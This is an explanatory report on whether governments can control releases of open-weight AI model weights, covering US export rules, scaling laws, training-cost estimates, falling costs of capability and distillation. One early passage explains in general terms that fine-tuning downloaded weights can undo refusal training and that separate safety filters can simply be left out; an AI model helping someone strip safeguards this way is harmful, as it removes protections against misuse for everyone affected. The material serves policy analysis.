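# Open-weight AI models and export controls: can the release of model weights be governed when training costs so much?

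## What is an open-weight release, and why might the cost of training decide whether it can be controlled?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen, and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude.

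Governments care about these releases because the most capable models may help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and because states compete over the technology. Whether a government could stop a release, as distinct from whether it should, depends partly on costs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Few organisations have that kind of money, so a regulator probably has only a handful of companies to watch. But copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so watching those companies may not help for long.

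### Weights, training and inference

A language model predicts the next piece of text through a very long calculation, in which it converts the text it is given into numbers and multiplies and adds them using its weights. The weights start random. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the predictions. Developers measure this work by the number of arithmetic operations, called training compute, which they usually write as a power of ten such as 10^26.

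When training ends, the developer has what is in effect a single computer file, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models (the most capable models at a given date). Running the trained model to get answers is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, so far more people can afford to misuse a model than to make one, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) pointed out. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI persuasion, training OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 probably cost millions of dollars, while anyone could run an open model of that size on rented cloud hardware for under $20 an hour.

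Frontier models are still seldom small enough to run on a home computer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise. It concludes that the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

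Open-weight models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with what others need to rebuild and change it, under a licence with few conditions. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training code and data private, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences. Someone who downloads such a model can run and alter it but could not train it again from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat apps and paid programming interfaces, to releases of weights, code and data together. For questions of control, the most important point in this range is where the weights become downloadable. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) draws the line between open and closed there, whatever else the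 developer publishes, because the developer then gives up exclusive control over how people use the model.

### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

A customer of a closed model sends a prompt to the developer's servers and gets a reply. After launch, the developer can still update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use, or shut the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A developer that has published its weights can do none of this to the copies people have downloaded.

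Someone who downloads the model can run it in private. A hospital can use it on patient records without sending them to another company, but the same privacy also protects someone who asks it for help writing malware.

The downloader can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. People use fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages or legal drafting, but it can also remove safeguards. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, so anyone who can adjust the weights can undo that training. Filters that run as separate programs around the model are even easier to avoid, because the downloader doesn't have to install them.

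Anyone who downloads the model can also pass it on, altered or not. Licences may forbid this or limit how the model is used, but they are hard to enforce against strangers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese users used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

The distinction between open-weight and closed models is not sharp. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that customers can weaken safeguards that way too. Many users of open-weight models never download the weights, and instead pay a company that hosts them. That company knows which model it is running and could monitor its use, perhaps together with the developer.

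### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the files, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misusers. However, people who already have copies can keep them, post them elsewhere or share them directly between machines.

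In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. *Frontier AI Regulation* records that within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everybody. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government "effectively withdrew a technology globally" with one letter to one company. The government could not do the same with DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, because no one company controls access to it.

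Flaws are also harder to fix when a release can't be undone. A closed developer fixes a flaw once and every customer gets the fix, while an open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Permanence does help researchers, because a downloaded model remains available. Kapoor and colleagues complain that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat the experiments that scientists ran on them. But a government that wants to prevent a release needs a control that works before the weights are published.

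### What counts as an export

The most readily available American tool is export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out the goods, software and technology that need a licence from BIS before they leave the country or reach foreign persons. A foreign person is, roughly, someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or a company incorporated abroad. BIS can also notify a single firm by letter that a named item now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, and Anthropic received one.

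Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, "in any manner", which includes sending a file abroad. An export can also take place within the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer, this is a "deemed export" to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It needs a licence whenever sending the same thing to that country would need one.

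The disclosure must be a "release", which BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) defines as an inspection that reveals the technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. Sharing a password that leads to such a release needs the same authorisation. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer executes and people can't readily read. The drafters were not thinking of neural networks, and weights do not fit neatly into either category. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology.

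### Three ways for a model to cross a border

Arguments about "exporting AI" often run together three quite different events.

When a developer publishes a model's weights on a public website, they become available everywhere at once, including in countries where the developer would never have been allowed to sell them. There is no buyer to screen or shipment to inspect. American rules give published material special treatment, which a later section explains.

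*Transferred or stolen weights.* A transfer or theft gives a copy of the weights to a particular recipient. A company might move its weights to a data centre overseas, or give a foreign employee access to them, and a licence requirement can govern both. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. A licence requirement won't stop a thief, so protection against theft depends on security. The weights are valuable to a thief because getting hold of them is, according to *Certified Safe*, "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A spy agency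 would presumably keep a stolen copy to itself, but someone else might post it online, as people did with LLaMA, making it as public as any deliberate release.

With remote access, the weights stay on a server in the United States, and only prompts and replies travel. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". For years this did not seem to count as an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces that view to a 2014 BIS opinion, which held that people who use software in the cloud without downloading it have not received an export of it.

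The June letter called this into question because it applied to ordinary users, who never have access to the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether the rules extend that far. It expects Commerce to respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, transferring some of the first model's ability without its weights. Two weeks after the letter, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but did not settle the legal question.

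In Washington, "remote access" can also mean renting advanced chips over the internet. A Chinese firm that cannot buy the chips may be able to train its own model on rented ones in a third country. The House of Representatives passed a bill about this in January 2026. One supporter argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). In November BIS (2026) issued a rule aimed at remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. Such measures affect who can make a model, but they do not control models that are already public.

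### The cost argument and its rival

The case that governments can control open-weight releases goes roughly like this.

1. Frontier capability needs very large training runs.
2. Few organisations can pay for them.
3. Governments can identify and regulate those organisations.
4. Nobody else reaches the same capability soon.
5. The governments concerned want to restrict release.

If all five hold, governments can decide which frontier weights the public gets. Call this the cost argument.

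The first premise rests on the scaling hypothesis, the view that capability keeps rising with more compute, data and parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), so that frontier models keep getting more expensive to train. If that is right, the list of organisations in the second premise should get shorter over time. How short it is now is open to dispute. *Artificial Influence* judged in 2023 that hobbyists could not afford to train models like GPT-3, but that many corporations, many universities and nearly all governments could.

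The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but it matters because stopping one laboratory from publishing achieves little if another publishes something as good a few months later. The fifth concerns the will to restrict releases. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting frontier open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards available. But an open letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) presents open weights as an important part of the foundation for American innovation and prosperity. Even Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, denies ever having advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

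The opposing argument is that it hardly matters how few organisations can afford to train a model, because the weights cost almost nothing to copy and need to get out only once to be available to everyone. *Artificial Influence* contrasts weights with centrifuges, uranium ore and drugs, which a thief can steal but not duplicate. High training costs may even make control harder, since *Frontier AI Regulation* expects attempts at theft to grow more sophisticated as the best models become harder to produce.

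In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, and that one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo a policy built on scarcity. They also cite the US attempt to restrict encryption software, which courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back.

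The two arguments are compatible. The cost argument is about the time before publication, when one of a few known companies holds the weights, and the copying argument is about everything afterwards. Even someone who accepts both may be unsure what to expect, because the outcome depends on how often frontier weights get out by a route that the government in question does not control, such as a foreign developer or a thief. It also depends on how much a delay is worth. Kapoor and Narayanan think restriction gains a few months at most, and would rather governments put their effort into defences that work whoever has the model. Someone who thinks those defences will be built during those months may value the delay more highly.

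The later sections test the premises, beginning with what a frontier training run costs and who can pay for one.

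## How much does it cost to train a frontier model, and who can pay?

Companies pay for ever larger training runs because of the scaling hypothesis, which is based largely on two sets of experiments, one at OpenAI in 2020 and the other at DeepMind in 2022.

### The scaling laws

Both teams measured a language model's errors with a number called the loss. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

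Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute, while details such as the depth of the network hardly mattered. For compute, the curve was

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. This is a power law, which means that every doubling of compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, here about 3.4%. The trends held over several powers of ten, so a company could estimate what a larger run would achieve before paying for it.

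With an exponent of only 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. The loss on real text can't fall to zero, because there is usually more than one sensible next word. The formula nevertheless predicts that it would with enough compute, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve would have to flatten out.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that does have a floor:

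L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and anything above E is the reducible loss. The published fit contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, provided the developer divides it well between parameters and data. (The original exponents give about 90 times.)

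That is much better than a million, but more compute can't remove most of the loss. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected formula, its loss is about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Using 50 times as much compute would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.90.

Still, small differences in loss can matter a lot. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and much less training data. By the corrected formula, their losses differ by less than 0.03, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than seven points above Gopher. The comparison also changed how developers divided compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra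 compute into a bigger model, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

The two scaling laws predict loss, while the scaling hypothesis is a stronger claim about what models can do. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessments did not put Grok 4 markedly ahead of smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements other laboratories had made. So compute helps, but a company that has little else may not get much of a lead from it.

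### From operations to dollars

To price a run, one first needs the number of operations. Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule of thumb that the industry still uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations would train a model of roughly 0.9 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens.

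Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a standard unit, can in theory perform nearly 10^15 operations per second, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour, and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A cluster of 30,000 chips would finish it in a little over three months.

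The estimate depends heavily on both assumptions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same method to estimate the costs of two Chinese developers. They assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed in the main training phase, and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. With those ranges, the same run could cost between about $120 million and $560 million.

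### What the price of a run leaves out

The $140 million covers chip rental for one successful training run. Before that run, a developer has usually spent much more on testing methods, generating training data, and training models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. At those rates, a company whose only final run cost $140 million would spend between $600 million and $1.5 billion on research compute, although some of that work would benefit later models.

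*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to add up the other costs, and it uses three methods.

Training costs can be estimated in three ways. The first treats the developer as the owner of its chips and counts the value they lose during the training run, plus electricity. AI hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips appear. The second multiplies chip-hours by cloud rental prices, which is easier but gives estimates about twice as high on average, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. The third covers the whole development of a model by multiplying the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4, to allow for experiments and failed attempts, and adding pay for researchers and engineers.

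Cottier and colleagues could apply the third method to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost, and energy made up at most 6%. Even this method leaves out the cost of buying training data and the cost of the data centre that houses the cluster.

GPT-4's cost depends heavily on what one counts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it cost "more than" $100 million, according to Fortune (2024), but did not specify what that included. The other figures below are estimates by Cottier and colleagues.

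| What the figure counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Lost value of hardware plus energy, final run only | $40 million |
| Lost value of hardware, whole development | $90 million |
| Altman's figure | more than $100 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

The last row matters most to a newcomer that can't rent chips. A developer that buys its chips keeps them after the training run, but it must raise the $800 million before the run starts.

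### Have runs reached a billion dollars?

With the first method, Cottier and colleagues estimated the training costs of 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it was released. The cost of such models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If costs kept growing at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million, they would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Fortune quoted an earlier date from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025.

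Later figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, show training costs growing faster. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI reports. At that pace, the most expensive training run would have passed $1 billion in late 2025.

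The public record doesn't show such a run. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, which still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. A tenfold rise in a little over three years is about a doubling each year, slower than either trend. Grok 4's training run is consistent with this. Renting chips for its 5 × 10^26 operations would cost about $700 million on the assumptions used earlier, and a company that owned its chips might pay half that.

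However, Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, and these are the models most likely to have cost a billion dollars. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research, as in 2025, and a tenth of the research share went to final runs, as in 2024, OpenAI would have spent $2.5 billion on final runs this year, spread over several models. One of them could easily have cost a billion, so the forecast is plausible, but nobody outside the companies has confirmed it.

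### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and the open-weight models of 2026

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model, with a technical report that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. That figure did more than any other to make frontier training look cheap. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It covered the final run, including the short stages that follow the main training. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. Many people still quoted it as if it were the cost of building a frontier AI company.

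DeepSeek's figure is credible for what it covers. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters to process each token. It uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion, and only those count towards the six-operations rule. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the run priced above. The same assumptions about chips and rent would put the cost at $4.6 million. DeepSeek's figure should therefore be compared with the $140 million for a single run, or GPT-4's $40 million, and not with OpenAI's $5 billion research compute bill for 2024.

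Developers of the largest open-weight models of 2026 have disclosed less. Moonshot, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 in July. The model has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion for each token, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻. Moonshot did not reveal the number or type of chips it used for the main training run, how long they ran or how many tokens they processed.

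Nobody can calculate the cost of K3 without knowing the number of training tokens, but the rule allows a rough estimate. Every 10 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and cost about $9 million on the earlier assumptions. Even 50 trillion tokens would cost less than $45 million, or about $175 million with the slowest chips and highest rents that Denain and Wu considered. The reinforcement learning that follows the main training would cost extra.

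That is not much money for a model so close to the frontier. In October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, and promised to release its weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

### Who can pay

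Many large companies and most governments could afford a $140 million run, and they could probably find the chips too. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of them. The 30,000 chips in the worked example are about 0.2% of the worldwide total.

Staying at the frontier costs far more. Epoch AI estimates, based on press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months of that year, and Z.ai spent $183 million in the first six. Between July and September 2026 alone, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, including the cost of serving its customers, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front,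 and the leading laboratories are planning infrastructure that would cost much more than their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

Developers don't have to own the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so they need enough revenue, or enough patient investors, to cover the rent. Few companies have either on this scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 600,000. These estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. China has perhaps half a dozen serious developers, including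 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but its six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

That makes roughly a dozen companies in two countries, the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the two countries' combined share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues, found about 75% of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China.

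The cost argument's second premise, that few organisations can pay, therefore holds quite well for the most advanced models at any given date. It holds less well for a fixed amount of compute, which is what a law would normally specify. Epoch AI reports that Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that kept the same threshold would soon have many more developers to monitor. If it kept raising the threshold, it would stop monitoring models that had counted as frontier a year or two before.

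The first premise, that frontier capability needs very large training runs, is true, but most of the money goes into finding out what to run. That knowledge is much harder to keep scarce than chips are. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor can get it from publications and rumours, or by training on a leading model's output, and then skip much of the experimentation. If so, latecomers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't, and a comparison of only three companies can't settle the question.

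## Does a high training cost keep a capability scarce?

Although the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, the cost of matching today's best keeps falling, because chips get cheaper and researchers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, the paper cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a claim by the company Mosaic two years later that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

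The fourth premise of the cost argument is that nobody else will reach the same capability soon. Whether this is true depends on how quickly the cost of reaching a given capability falls, and on who can take advantage of the lower cost.

### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

Part of the fall comes from better software, which researchers usually call algorithmic progress. They measure it by how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted a version of the Hoffmann scaling law in which parameters and training data become more valuable over time. In place of the number of parameters, N, they put

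N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year and a is the rate of improvement. They treated training tokens the same way, with a separate rate. The fit finds the rates that best account for newer models doing better than older ones of the same size. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Rounded to eight months, that is a fall of about 2.8 times a year.

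Two models illustrate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, after an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations of training. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133 in December 2024, after 3.3 × 10^24. DeepSeek therefore got a somewhat better model from about a sixth of the compute, 21 months later. That is a 2.9-fold reduction in compute per year, or a little more given V3's higher score.

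Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. Their estimated rate implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2014 and 2023, but they did not observe a saving that large between any two models in their data. They also warned that an improvement that helps large models may do little for small ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that last point in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Together, the innovations they tested this way reduced compute needs less than tenfold. Most of the historical gain seems to have come from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. One was the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models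 now use. The other was the rebalancing of parameters and data that followed Chinchilla. They extrapolate that algorithmic progress at the frontier ran at about 2.1 times a year. A developer that had stuck to runs of 10^16 operations might have gained only 20-fold from such progress in a decade, less than from cheaper chips.

This gives a government some reassurance about hobbyists but less about companies. A single H100 performs 10^16 operations in about 25 seconds on the assumptions used earlier, while $10 million buys roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. The result also depends on a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

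Other recent estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, now gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and he suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He also accepts that his earlier method wrongly assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given date, which might have inflated the estimated rate as much as ninefold.

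MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate in the range. It tracks the model that has reached each capability score with the least compute so far. Ho notes that trend lines of this kind often pass through only a handful of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an estimate of two to six times a year.

### Cheaper for followers, and for leaders too

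Falling costs don't let everyone catch up. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both conversions become more efficient over time, so each year a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

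They imagine three actors: a large investor in compute, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor trains one, followed some time later by the company and eventually by the individual. By then, the large investor's models have capabilities far beyond X.

Epoch AI's index shows a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The first open-weight model to score higher was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 that month, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

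A persistent lead is good for the leader's business, but it only improves safety if the leader can use it for defence. A model that can find security holes remains dangerous after a better one appears. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to find and fix the holes first. They doubt this would work in every field, and say biotechnology may favour the attacker. Leads can also shrink when performance on a task has a ceiling, as it does for recognising handwritten digits, because the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up.

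The model makes three simplifying assumptions, all of which the paper later relaxes. The first is that budgets stay constant, whereas in practice the leaders have increased theirs fastest. The second is that every actor benefits equally from new methods, whereas leading laboratories now keep many of theirs secret. Correcting these two assumptions makes followers wait longer. The third is that actors can only use models they have trained themselves, which is no longer true once somebody publishes weights.

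### A billion-dollar capability on a ten-million-dollar budget

The wait is easy to calculate. If the cost of a capability halves every h years, then

cost after t years = starting cost × 2^(−t/h)

If a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost halves every eight months, it will cost $125 million in two years and about $16 million in four. An actor with $10 million would have to wait about 4.4 years for the cost to fall a hundredfold. With a halving time of 5 or 14 months, roughly the ends of the confidence interval, the wait would be 2.8 or 7.8 years.

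This assumes that progress continues at the historical rate, that the actor learns of each improvement as soon as anyone does, and that the improvements work at the actor's scale. It also assumes that the actor spends all $10 million on the final training run. If experiments took three-quarters of the budget, the actor would have to wait for two more halvings, or another 16 months.

The estimates so far assume constant chip prices. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Combined with the software trend, this means the training cost halves every six months. The $1 billion capability then costs about $63 million after two years and $4 million after four, and the wait falls to 3.3 years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a slower rate of hardware improvement, about 1.3 times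 a year, which would make the wait 3.5 years.

The rate of software progress matters far more, as the table shows.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in cost | Cost after two years | Wait with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | $230 million | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | $125 million | 4.4 years |
| The same, plus cheaper chips | 4× | $63 million | 3.3 years |
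| Ho's later guess, for Epoch AI | 10× | $10 million | 2 years |
| MIRI | 60× | $0.3 million | 1.1 years |

Estimates of how long a capability will stay out of reach of small companies therefore range from one year to six. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments with compute-based rules would have to keep lowering the threshold above which they monitor training runs, and that dangerous runs would start to fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough for a dangerous run, such rules would probably stop working altogether.

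### Learning from the leader's model

A follower can cut the wait further by distillation. It sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and collects the answers, often with the working included. It discards answers that fail some check, such as wrong solutions to maths problems. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token, as it would with any other text. The student sees finished solutions to exactly the kinds of task its developer cares about, and those are rare in ordinary web pages. (Strictly, distillation means training the student on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which outsiders usually can't see. Most people now use the word for both.)

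Distillation can save a lot of training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute. More recently, DeepSeek used output from its R1 model to train several smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) compares these models on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

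| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this distillation, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to train V3. But Alibaba had already trained the students on ordinary text, and distillation added a way of solving problems to what they had learned. Smaller students picked up less of R1's ability.

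Ho lists other limits to distillation. Distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts, and they may score higher than their abilities warrant on benchmarks their developers had in mind. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and a follower still has to do that itself. A leader can also keep its best model off the market so that followers can't query it. Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, probably less than ten, and by much more if the follower wants only one narrow skill.

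In the worked example, a fourfold saving is equivalent to halving the cost twice. With cheaper chips included, it would cut the wait from 3.3 years to 2.3. Some of this reduction may be counted twice, since estimates of software progress can include gains from distilled models.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude's outputs. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using "proxy networks and fraudulent accounts" to harvest the outputs of American models, and that much of China's apparent progress depended on this.

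The public can check only part of the case, because the committees relied partly on classified briefings and their report has a classified annex. The companies they name as sources of documents or briefings are Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding firm Anysphere, all American businesses that they questioned about adopting Chinese models. Such companies can show how widely people use those models, but probably not how anyone trained them. Anthropic is better placed to see extraction, but it competes with the firms it accuses.

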